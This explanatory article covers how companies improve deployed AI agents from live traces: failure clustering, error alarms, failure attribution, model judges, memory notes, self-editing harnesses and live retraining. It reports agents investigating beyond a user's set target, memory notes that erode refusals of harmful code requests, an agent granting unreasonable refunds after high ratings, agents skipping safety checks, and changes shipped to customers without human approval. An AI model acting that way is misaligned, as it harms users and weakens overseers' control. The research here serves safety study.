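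An agent then reads the clusters along with recent logs, forms a hypothesis about the fault and writes a candidate fix. It submits the fix as a draft pull request, a proposed code change that others can inspect before merging it into the main program. It also tests the fix on ViBench, Replit's set of app-building tasks, and compares the results with recent baselines and data from live use. It then recommends shipping, reworking or dropping the change. The agent records failed attempts so that later runs do not repeat them.

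In ZenML's main example, Telescope found a small but growing cluster of sessions in which the agent's working environment failed to set up properly from a cold start. The problem raised no error and was not obvious from Replit's overall figures. The agent read the affected traces, proposed a patch, added a test for the fault and used ViBench to confirm that ordinary sessions still worked. Engineers approved the change and released it the same day, and users' sentiment then recovered. The example includes no figures for the size of the cluster or the recovery, and no comparison group.

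### How much of the loop runs by itself

Replit has given two accounts of how much people control this process. Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of Replit's blog, dates the written account to 23 June 2026. According to ZenML's summary of that account, engineers review the evidence, "own launch decisions", and choose which hypotheses deserve computing time and which tests the agent must pass.

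Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, had described the loop differently at SaaStr's software conference the month before (SaaStr, *Amjad Masad*). CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI* quotes him as saying that an internal agent looks at everyone's traces every night, finds what is broken and writes a pull request with changes to the prompts. The change goes to production as an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. "That's autonomous now," he said. SaaStr also described the loop as autonomous and reported Masad's remark that it improves the agent's context, not its weights.

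Both accounts could be true if the agent starts experiments alone and engineers decide only whether a successful version goes to everyone. But A/B tests run on real customers, so some of them would still receive an update that nobody had approved. Masad did not make clear who merges the change. The written account is the better guide because it specifies which decisions people make, although Replit may have changed its practice in the weeks between the two accounts. Human review may also be decreasing. In a later interview, Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, Masad said that his engineers look at code only when it is about to go live and that the company increasingly automates that review.

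### Grouping steps instead of sessions

Telescope needs a summary of every session, but Dar (2026) argues in *Taxi* that running a language model over every trace costs too much at production volumes. Taxi, which the security company Rival described in November 2026, instead groups single steps, such as a message, a tool call or a tool result.

In its simplest form, Taxi gives each step an embedding and sorts the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of clusters, assigns each step to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until little changes. A language model names each cluster after reading only a small sample of its steps, and new steps join the cluster with the nearest centre. Where the wording is predictable, as in error messages, Taxi can use text patterns instead. A coding agent can then improve the result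 by reading steps from the centre and edge of each cluster, splitting mixed clusters and merging duplicates. In an experimental option, a cheaper decision model matches each step to one of a set of written definitions, or leaves it unassigned when the model's confidence is too low.

Dar reports five production cases in which the clusters exposed a fault that the outcomes of the runs had hidden:

- A search tool wrongly reported "no matches found" for valid search patterns. The agent tried other routes and often finished its task, so no single run looked faulty.
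- Agents investigated material beyond the target that the user had set, and still completed the task.
- Many runs worked out the same unchanging fact about the infrastructure from scratch. None failed, but together they wasted thousands of steps.
- Agents repeatedly tried to use a tool that nobody had installed, then abandoned that line of work.
- A revoked access credential caused failures in many unrelated runs, which engineers might otherwise have investigated one by one.

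Dar calls these reports anecdotal and doesn't say how many clusters engineers inspected without finding anything. Counting error messages would probably have caught the revoked credential too. The repeated lookups and the runs that exceeded their limits are better evidence for the method, because those runs finished their tasks and raised no error. The delivery assistant could have a similar fault if it asked every customer for a tracking number that was already on file. Those conversations would still count as resolved, so the fault would show up only as a cluster of thousands of identical questions.

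### Telling a bad release from bad luck

Clusters build up over days, but a company wants to know within hours whether a new release has broken something. It can count each type of error and raise an alarm when a count jumps, though counts also jump by chance.

If errors arrive independently at a steady average of λ an hour, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing k or more in an hour:

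P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λʲ / j!, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

If one type of error averages 3 an hour, 9 or more will occur by chance in about 0.38% of hours. A company that watches 200 such types and sets its alarms to go off at 9 errors will get 200 × 0.0038, or about 0.8 false alarms an hour, which is 18 a day.

Suresh (2026), in *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production*, describes a filter of this kind for one of LangChain's own agents. According to the technical site Halfbuilt, the filter strips timestamps and identifiers from error messages so that equivalent errors count as one type, then compares the first 60 minutes after a release with the previous seven days. It flags a count so high that it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If three errors of a type are expected in that hour, seven trigger an alarm, and 200 such types would produce nearly seven false alarms. As a second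 filter, a triage agent looks for a causal link between the code change and the error before a coding agent drafts a fix, according to daily.dev's *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production*. LangChain now sells a similar sequence as a product, LangSmith Engine, according to VentureBeat's *LangSmith Engine closes the agent debugging loop automatically*.

Raising the threshold to 11 errors would cut the false alarms across 200 types to between one and two a day, but the company would miss more real faults. Even with the threshold at 9, an update that doubles an error from 3 an hour to 6 has only a 15% chance of setting off the alarm in any given hour. Counting over six hours detects the doubling much more reliably, but customers live with the fault for that long. The baseline over six hours is 18 errors, and reaching 31 by chance is about as unlikely as reaching 9 in one hour. With the alarm set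 at 31, a doubled rate triggers it 82% of the time.

Errors are rarely as independent as the formula assumes. One broken connection can produce 50 failures in a minute, and busier days bring more errors. The company can test the filter by running it on past weeks in which it released nothing. If the filter raises far more alarms than the 0.8 an hour the formula predicts, the company should count errors per 1,000 conversations, compare each hour with the same hour of earlier weeks, or set the threshold from past counts.

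### Quiet departures and rare disasters

Software that sorts only complaints and handovers misses customers who leave without complaining. If a customer reads "wait two days", closes the window and books with a competitor next time, her case counts as resolved because no member of staff took over. In Braintrust's account, Luis Héctor Chávez, Replit's chief technology officer, raises this worry about people who are "experiencing the same pain but not expressing it". When his team examined where new users dropped out, it found that many were struggling to add a login system to their applications, which no single bug report would have shown.

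The delivery company can run the same check by counting where conversations stop. If 30% of customers leave straight after the first reply about customs, compared with 8% after the first reply about a change of address, someone should read the customs conversations even if nobody has complained. Customers may also leave early because the reply answered their question. To find out, the company can check whether they later phoned, started a new conversation or had a parcel returned.

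Severe cases can go unnoticed even when customers do complain. Suppose a cluster called "parcel late" holds 600 conversations, and three of them concern refrigerated medicine. If a model names the cluster from 20 random conversations, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes none of the three. If an ordinary delay costs €4 and spoiled medicine costs €2,000, the three cost €6,000 in total and the other 597 less than €2,400. Reading conversations at the edge of a cluster, as Taxi's coding agent does, helps only if the severe ones are worded unusually. But HDBSCAN might leave such conversations out of every cluster, so a team that works through clusters by size would never reach them.

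Severity therefore needs a separate check before any grouping. A program can score every conversation for possible harm and send the worst straight to a reviewer, however few there are. The company can test this by adding a few invented medicine cases to the day's traces and checking whether they reach a reviewer.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

The engineer or agent who receives a cluster has to work out what to change. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that agents can fail silently, and that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. In the case of the missing customs code, the failure became visible when the customer came back annoyed, but the assistant had given the bad advice two days earlier, so a warmer apology would not fix the cause. The advice may itself have resulted from an earlier fault,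 if the assistant's lookup tool returned "awaiting documents" without specifying which document was missing.

Developers often ask a language model to read the trace and name the first mistake. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether such answers identify causes. They took failed runs of a coding agent, restored the exact state after a given step and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(hₜ), the chance of success given everything up to step t. The loss at each step is

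Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

If the chance of success is 60% after step 4 and 10% after step 5, the agent lost most of its chances at step 5, even if the first error message appears at step 12.

The researchers measured 47 failed runs of their first agent this way and compared the results with the answers of four OpenAI models acting as judges. The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps the judges named. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. The two newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting it at a step chosen by a judge did not improve it.

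A named step with no drop may still contain a real mistake from which the agent usually recovers. The results also come from programming tasks with automatic tests, and the researchers drew the failed runs from only 21 of the 150 tasks, which the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts. Analyzing each failed run took 331 restarts on average, far too many for routine use. Still, the finding is a good reason to treat a model's diagnosis as a hypothesis.

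A check that takes less work applies the same idea to one suspected cause at a time. The delivery company can rewind a stored conversation on a test server, correct the suspected step and have a simulated customer continue the conversation from there a few dozen times. If the results are no better than without the correction, that step was not the cause. After a release, the company can also replay the failing cases on the old version. An error that also occurs there did not come from the new code, even if the triage agent concluded that it did.

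### Judges that share the product's mistakes

Models summarise the failures, name the clusters and test the fixes in much of this work. ZenML warns that a judging agent with similar abilities to the agent it judges may fail in the same way. If the assistant and its judge both rely on the old duty rule, the judge will approve the answer about the €90 jacket, and the conversation will never enter a failure cluster.

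Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Dar ran four models from three companies on 2,737 warnings from a code-scanning tool, each either a real vulnerability or a false alarm. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one code repository whose answer key may be faulty. Without that repository, all four were still wrong on 309, compared with an expected 65 or so. Their task differed from a judge's, but the overlap shows why a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. Shen and colleagues found even closer agreement within one family. Two GPT-6 judges chose the same step in 52 of 57 runs, so their votes shouldn't count as independent.

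The company needs evidence that does not come from a similar model. Staff can grade a random sample of conversations that the judge approved, without seeing its verdict, and a returned parcel can reveal bad advice that every model accepted. Known failures can also be used to test a check. In Taxi, an automatic check can come with examples of runs that went wrong, and if it fails to flag any of them, Taxi reports the check as broken, even if all the current traces pass. The delivery company could do the same with a dozen old customs answers that staff know to be wrong, and add new ones whenever the rules change.

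## Changing memory, instructions and tools while the model stays fixed

Once triage identifies a fault, someone has to decide which part of the product to change. The table compares the options and splits the harness into instructions and tools, which here include the program code.

| What changes | Cost | Speed | Reach | Readability | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Almost nothing per note | Seconds to minutes | One customer, or everyone if the memory is shared | Plain text, but possibly thousands of notes | Delete the note and any notes derived from it |
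| Instructions | An edit and a round of tests | Hours | Everyone who uses the assistant | Plain text | Restore the old text |
| Tools | Engineers' time and tests | Hours to days | Every conversation that uses the tool | Readable to engineers | Restore the old code |
| Weights | Training data, computing time and full retesting | Hours to weeks | Everyone on that version of the model | Unreadable | Restore the old checkpoint, which also removes everything else the new one learned |

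A team should usually make the smallest change that fixes the failure, meaning the one that affects the fewest other conversations. For the missing customs code, a note in the annoyed customer's memory would be too small a change, because it wouldn't help the next customer. An instruction to check for a code would apply to every customer, but the model may not always follow it, and it would take up space even in conversations about opening times. If the lookup tool returns only "awaiting documents", engineers could make it return "customs code missing" instead. The assistant would then get the right information when it needs it, without any change to conversations about other parcels. Retraining the weights might also work, but the company would have to repeat all its tests to fix one status message.

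Small changes, such as adding notes, have limits. Repairing a broken tool is better than writing twenty notes that each work around it, and no note will give a model an ability it lacks.

Still, a fixed model can improve a good deal with better notes. In *Continual Learning, Not Training*, Jaglan and Barnes (2025) used GPT-5 to review how the smaller GPT-5-mini investigated a simulated cyberattack and to write short guides from its mistakes. With the guides, GPT-5-mini answered 54.1% of 98 questions correctly, up from 33.7%, and used 45% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). These guides came from the same attack as the questions, but they also raised accuracy on a different attack from 28% to 41%, which is better evidence that they contained general lessons. The experiment didn't include a retrained model, so it can't show whether guides work better than retraining.

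### Learning through stored notes

In memory-based learning, a program extracts a lesson from a finished conversation, stores it, retrieves it when a similar case comes up, and later revises or deletes it. *Learning on the Job* describes one way to do this with Spark, a shared memory system. The Memory Company makes Spark and also ran the experiment.

After a conversation ends, the model reads the record and any feedback, then writes one rule in the form "when this happens, do that". For the delivery company, this could be the earlier instruction about missing customs codes, limited to parcels crossing a customs border. If the only feedback is that the conversation failed, the model can record only what to avoid, because it has no evidence of what would have worked. It also can't save notes during a conversation, so a confident mistake doesn't enter the memory before the outcome is known.

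Automatic filters reject malicious or worthless notes and merge duplicates into existing ones. Spark stores the rest with a title and the question a future agent might ask when it needs the rule. In later conversations, the agent searches the memory by describing the customer's request and its proposed solution. The notes it finds are added to the text the model reads, but the company's documents take precedence if the two conflict. The agent then reports whether each note helped, which changes the note's rank in later searches. Other programs remove notes that are no longer useful and try to reconcile contradictory ones.

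Automatic deletion can remove the wrong notes. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), selecting notes purely by task performance gradually eliminates safety notes. A note that forbids the assistant to read out a recipient's address will rarely help resolve a conversation and may hinder some, so a program that keeps the most helpful notes would delete it. Such rules belong in the fixed instructions or in program code, where the clean-up can't delete them.

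The experiment used 97 simulated banking tasks governed by about 700 policy documents, which the agent could search in every condition. An agent built on the openly available model Mistral Large attempted each task four times. Without memory, it succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. The rate was 10.3% when it wrote notes based only on whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With these corrections, the number of tasks it solved rose from 9 on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

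After solving a task with the help of corrections, the Mistral agent solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from verdicts alone. The gains apply only to recurring problems, because the agent attempted the same tasks four times, although the simulated customers varied their wording. The feedback was always right, which a delivery company can't count on, and each condition ran only once.

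A correct note can still do harm if an agent uses it on the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent several kinds of faulty program to repair, such as programs with errors at the boundary of a range or in the order of results. After each of 12 rounds, a model could propose a new note of 360 characters, which had to pass tests before the agent could use it. The researchers then compared two ways of using the same accepted notes. When the agent used the latest note on every task, its average score on hidden tests was 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent that never learned. When it used each note only on the kind of task that had produced it, the score was 0.816.

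In 27 further runs with the kinds of task in random order, using restricted notes scored 0.063 higher than using shared notes and 0.055 higher than no learning. The tasks were generated programming exercises, each labeled by kind. The delivery company would have to sort questions itself, and a tracking question misfiled under customs would get the wrong notes.

### How far a false note reaches

Suppose a staff member mistakenly tells a customer that returns need no label, and the memory program turns this into a general rule. The rule affects only one user if it is stored in a personal memory, but it affects 300 conversations a day if it is stored in a shared memory and the assistant retrieves it in 3% of its 10,000 daily conversations.

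If half of the retrievals lead to a wrong answer, the shared note causes 150 wrong answers a day, which cost €6,000 at the earlier estimate of €40 each. The weekly review of 200 random conversations would include about three of those answers on average and would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But by then, more than 1,000 customers could have received wrong answers.

The company can find such a note sooner if it records which notes each reply used and randomly withholds each shared note in 10% of the cases where the assistant would have retrieved it. If the assistant resolves 80% of conversations without the note but only 60% with it, one day of data would probably be enough to distinguish the gap from chance. This test doesn't help when the false answer pleases customers, as with the duty-free jacket.

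A safer default is to keep a new lesson personal until several unrelated conversations support it, then share it. But if the program that writes the notes makes the same mistake in every similar conversation, it can put the same false note into thousands of personal memories, where it is harder to find and remove than in a shared memory.

Stored notes can also become false. When a country abolishes its duty exemption, the old note "parcels under €150 are duty-free" may remain alongside a new one, "duty now applies to all parcels". The system might retrieve the old note when a customer mentions a €90 jacket and the new one when a customer asks about "the new customs rules", so the answer would depend on the wording of the question. Ranking notes by how often they help won't reliably solve this, because the old note may have helped for months before the rule changed.

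One of Spark's protections could make this worse. The model is not allowed to contradict or weaken a rule that the system has marked as verified, and must record any conflict in a separate note. This prevents one odd conversation from overturning good advice, but it also protects a correct rule that became wrong in July, so each note should include its source and a date for rechecking. MemTX, a research system described in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), records where a note came from, when it is valid and what depends on it, and separates writing a note from accepting it as true. When the duty rule changes, the company could use such records to find every note that relied on the old one.

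### Letting an agent edit its own harness

Developers can also automate changes to instructions and tools. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model improves the harness it runs in, without help from engineers or a stronger model. It attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one recurring cause, and each edit is tested.

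The researchers divide the tasks into two groups. The model sees its failures on the first group but never sees the second. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passes on the two groups, the system accepts an edit only when

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0

The system therefore rejects an edit that gains ten passes in one group but loses one in the other. It merges the accepted edits into the next version of the harness and starts again.

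Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and errands that involve several apps (AppWorld). These are the overall pass rates before and after:

| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 18.0% → 36.7% | 46.1% → 57.0% |
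| SWE-bench Verified | 46.0% → 52.5% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 52.0% → 55.5% |
| AppWorld | 48.6% → 58.9% | 22.5% → 52.2% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

The accepted edits were often mundane. MiniMax's new harness included instructions for the model to create the required output file early and to change its approach after 50 tool messages. Qwen's included an instruction not to repeat a failed command unchanged.

All nine combinations improved on both groups of tasks, but the second, hidden group is not an independent test, because its results helped decide which edits were kept. An edit that does nothing also has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing if random variation moves the two scores independently. The gains varied, and on SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5's pass rate on the hidden group rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra success in 66 attempts. The starting harness was also deliberately bare, so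 a company that has tuned its instructions for a year should expect smaller gains.

Even an imperfect test can make the difference between progress and decline. Cheng and colleagues show that a stream of edits improves a product on average only if

παG > (1 − π)βL

where π is the share of proposed edits that help, G is their average gain, L is the average loss from the others, and α and β are the shares of helpful and harmful edits that pass the test. Suppose 30% of the edits proposed for the delivery assistant raise its resolved share by one percentage point and the rest lower it by half a point. Releasing all of them would change the share by 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 points per proposal. With a test that passes 80% of the helpful edits and 20% of the harmful ones, the average becomes 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.17 points.

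*Self-Harness* leaves the model to work out the cause of a failure from the failed run alone, and its tests don't check whether an edit has copied answers into the instructions. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Before editing starts, its system runs the agent on each training task with the correct answer supplied, to obtain an example of a successful run. A separate agent rejects runs that merely repeat the answer without doing the work. When the agent later fails the task without the answer, the system compares the two runs and treats the first step where they differ as the probable cause.

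Different agents carry out the tasks, judge the results, write the edits and decide whether to accept them. An edit fails if it includes the training questions and their answers, or if it adds more than five worked examples to a file. If it passes these checks, the edited version must do at least as well as the current one on the latest batch of 40 tasks and lose no more than one task on each of the previous two batches. The researchers use a separate validation set to choose which version to keep, and report results on a third set not used for selection. Their figures are therefore more trustworthy than those for *Self-Harness*, although they did not compare the two systems directly.

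On three public benchmarks, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 92.9% for answering questions from search results, from 62.8% to 70.9% for reasoning over office documents, and from 44.3% to 76.4% for editing spreadsheets. On questions about telecoms networks from Huawei, where the researchers work, it rose from 43.4% to 86.9%. Accuracy on these questions was 57.8% without the successful example runs and 80.1% without the check for copied answers and excess examples. Outsiders can't check the Huawei results because the questions are internal. Two good runs may take different routes, so the first divergence is sometimes harmless. But the idea suits the delivery company, because its staff produce a successful version of a failed conversation every time they take one over.

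### Edits that pass through code review

Warp, which makes a development environment for programmers, automates proposals for changing its agents' instructions and leaves the decision to people. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026), an article on the website of Warp's model supplier, Anthropic, describes the process. Each agent gets its instructions from a plain-text file called a skill. A second agent runs on a schedule, collects people's comments on the first agent's work, compares them with what the first agent did and proposes a small edit to that agent's skill file. It submits the edit as a pull request with an explanation of the comments that prompted it. A person reviews and merges the edit, and the next run uses the new text.

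In Segner's example, an agent that labels incoming reports on Warp's public code left the label "ready to spec" off a report. The label tells contributors that they can start planning a solution. A maintainer commented on the report, saying which label he had expected and why. The scheduled agent found the comment and proposed changing the skill to apply the label when a report describes a real problem, even if nobody has decided what the solution should look like.

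Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, recommends explaining the reasons for a rule and prefers general principles to exhaustive lists. The company also assumes some feedback will be wrong, so it advises teams to limit whose comments count and to have a person do either the filtering or the final review. Segner reports no measurements of whether the agents improved. The clearest advantage of this arrangement is that the team can see who approved each sentence and why.

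Reviewing edits one at a time can still miss conflicts between them. Instructions to keep answers under three sentences and to list every document a parcel needs are each reasonable, but the assistant can't follow both when a parcel needs six documents. A file with 20 instructions has 190 pairs that might conflict, and one with 200 has 19,900. The algorithm in *Self-Harness* merges edits that passed separately, but has no acceptance test for the combination. The delivery company should test the merged version before release.

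Engineers should also remove instructions from time to time. They can take out one line, replay old conversations, and leave the line out if nothing gets worse. Before removing a line about rare emergencies, they need test cases that contain such emergencies, or the line will seem useless. Splitting a long instruction file also helps, because the assistant can then read the customs instructions only when a customer asks about customs. Warp similarly keeps its skill files small and has them refer to other files for detail.

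### Unsafe behaviour from ordinary experience

Most of these methods keep changes that help with ordinary tasks, and such changes can also make a product less safe. In most of the experiments below, this happened without an attacker, though attackers can also plant notes deliberately. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a coding agent strategy notes it had drawn from three rounds of normal programming work. With the notes, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

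They also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time took the action with the best record even though it harmed the user or the business. Without memory, none of the models did so. The researchers designed the histories to favor the shortcut, so the result shows that such patterns can mislead models but doesn't measure how often they arise in practice.

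In a simulated service job, an agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, its memory linked refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The test was small, with ten questions every ten rounds, but the delivery company could easily have the same problem, since customers who get refunds tend to be pleased.

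Tools and workflows caused similar problems. Shao and colleagues had agents build a tool for one task and then gave them a related task with a security risk. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In another test, an automatic search for a better coding workflow produced one that made three attempts and picked the best. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favored detailed answers, and a harmful program can be more detailed than a harmless imitation of one.

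Later work supports the findings on memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven models it tested carried out more harmful requests after being given notes from harmless tasks only. On one set of web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% with the notes, but only to 38% with extra instructions of the same length, so the content of the notes caused the change, not the longer prompt. The notes taught the agents how to finish tasks and contained little about when to stop. GPT-4o carried out even more harmful requests when it retrieved more notes at once. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that removing a memory that had already gone wrong substantially reduced unsafe answers.

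Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the simulated user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note about it. In new sessions, the agents faced high-stakes tasks where a simple check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, they skipped the check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task.

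Liang and colleagues describe the error in terms of scope. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the lesson from a conversation H really applies, and sc(m) the situations that the note m covers. The note is too broad if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

that is, if it covers at least one situation where the lesson doesn't hold. A model judge rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than what the user had said. Better notes would solve only part of the problem, because agents that read the original conversation instead of a note still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases.

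The known fixes reduce the harm but don't remove it. When Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Unsafe choices in the shortcut cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that adding notes about past refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

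Tests of ordinary performance will not reveal the problem. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), five agents revised their stored skills over 100 steps and kept the versions that did best on harmless tasks. Performance on those tasks rose by 9.6 percentage points on average, but the agents carried out more harmful requests. A rule like the one in *Self-Harness* would have accepted such changes if its tasks contained no harmful requests.

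The delivery company should therefore keep a set of requests that the assistant should refuse or check first, such as a caller's request to redirect someone else's parcel. It can replay them every night, once with the current notes and once with the memory switched off. If the assistant redirects 10 of 100 parcels with its notes and 2 without them, the notes probably caused the extra eight. For refunds, a limit in the program code is safer than any test, because a refund tool that requires staff approval won't pay out without it, whatever the notes contain.

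## Retraining the model on live use

Training the weights can improve a model in ways that notes and instructions can't, but it can also change answers that have nothing to do with the original fault. A click predictor is the simplest example of how it works. Suppose the delivery company wants to predict whether a customer will open the tracking link in a text message. Its predictor has one weight, w, and one input, x, which is 1 if the message reports a delay and 0 if it doesn't. The predicted chance of a click is p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). After each message, the program records y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and updates the weight:

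w ← w − η(p − y)x

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. At the start w = 0, so the prediction for a message about a delay (x = 1) is p = 0.5. If the customer clicks (y = 1) and η = 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) × 1 = 0.05, which raises the next prediction to 0.512. If the next customer doesn't click, the weight drops back to about −0.001.

A higher learning rate lets the predictor correct errors faster but makes its estimates less steady. Suppose the true click rate for these messages is 20%. With η = 0.1, the predictor halves a small error in about 43 messages, but individual clicks keep pushing its estimate about four percentage points above or below the true rate. With η = 0.01, the estimate typically strays by only about one point, but halving a small error takes about 430 messages.

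### Every click, every few hours or every month

A company can update a model after every event, in frequent batches or on a schedule. Updating after every event follows changes fastest, but one strange click affects the next user before anyone can test the result. Batches collected over minutes or hours average out some of the noise. A weekly or monthly schedule gives staff time to clean the data and test the new version, but users keep getting the old version until then.

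*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its recommendation models in close to real time. One data queue carries users' actions and another carries the data the model used for each recommendation. A program matches the two to make training examples. Since people may buy an item days after seeing it, the program keeps unmatched recommendation data on disk. Training machines update the model as examples arrive and, about once a minute, send the changes to the machines that serve users.

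Frequent updates are practical because most of the model consists of tables with a separate row of numbers for each user or item, and a click changes only a few rows. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100,000 changed rows would come to about 400 megabytes a minute, while a whole model takes up several terabytes. The weights that all users share change more slowly, so the serving machines receive them only once a day.

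Liu and colleagues tested how much the frequency of updates matters by training a click predictor on five days of advertising data and testing it on the next two. They measured the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Without further training, this was about 79.4%. It rose to 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly ones. They conclude that updates should be as frequent as possible, but going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 percentage points. In a live comparison on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. They don't give the underlying scores, so it is hard to tell why the gain was so much larger.

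A language model has no separate row for each customer. Almost any update affects weights it also uses for other questions, so training it on customs codes can change its answers about refunds. The amount of feedback also limits how often the model can be retrained. In five hours, the delivery company gets about 2,080 conversations, 420 handovers and 42 ratings, too few to justify a new checkpoint.

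### Reinforcement learning from live responses

In reinforcement learning from live use, the current model responds to real requests and a program computes a reward from what each user does next. Training then updates the weights, as with Cursor's Tab, and the new checkpoint handles the next requests. A common objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

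Here θ is the model's weights, x is a user's request with the conversation so far, and y is the model's response. r(x, y) is the reward for that response, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to request x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a reference model, usually a copy saved before this training began. E is the average over users' requests and the current model's sampled responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more.

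The penalty protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure, but it can also protect bad advice. Suppose the reference version of the delivery assistant tells customers to wait 90% of the time and asks about a customs code 10% of the time. Asking earns a reward of 1, and telling customers to wait earns 0. The objective is largest when the probability of each response is proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β), so the assistant should ask 23% of the time under a strong penalty (β = 1) and 94% of the time under a weaker one (β = 0.2). The strong penalty would therefore preserve much of the bad advice.

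The penalty's effect also depends on which version of the model serves as the reference. If the company replaces the reference with the newest checkpoint after every cycle, the penalty limits the change in each cycle but not the total change, which can add up over the 144 five-hour cycles in 30 days.

Training programs can't compute the divergence over every possible response, so they estimate it from the sampled ones. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how a common estimate can destabilise training. Many open-source programs use (k − 1) − log k, where k is π_ref(y | x) divided by π_θ(y | x). This works well while the two models are close, but if the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to give a sampled response, that response alone contributes 992 to the estimate. Cursor uses −log k instead, so the same response contributes −6.9.

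Training also requires working out whether a reward is better or worse than expected. In simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the program compares each attempt with the group's average. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure to Cursor, points out that with real users there is only one attempt. Suppose the delivery assistant resolves 80% of conversations overall but only 30% of those about a certain customs form. Compared with other attempts at the same question, a success counts as 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a failure as −0.3. Compared with the overall average, a success counts as only 0.2 and a failure as −0.8. These distortions cancel out over many conversations, but they add noise, so live training needs large batches.

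A single reward at the end of a long session also provides little information about which step was wrong, and one mistake among hundreds of tool calls would barely affect it. Cursor therefore added text feedback in the later Composer 2.5. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and checks how the reminder changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model towards the changed probabilities for that turn only.

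### Why fresh data is easier to learn from

Data is on-policy if it comes from the same version of the model that the company is training, and off-policy if it comes from another version. Suppose last month's delivery assistant told customers to wait in 90% of customs cases, and today's asks about the code in 90% of them. Last month's log then consists mostly of a mistake that today's assistant rarely makes, and it has few examples of how customers react to the question about the code.

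The training program can correct for this by multiplying each old example by the ratio

ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

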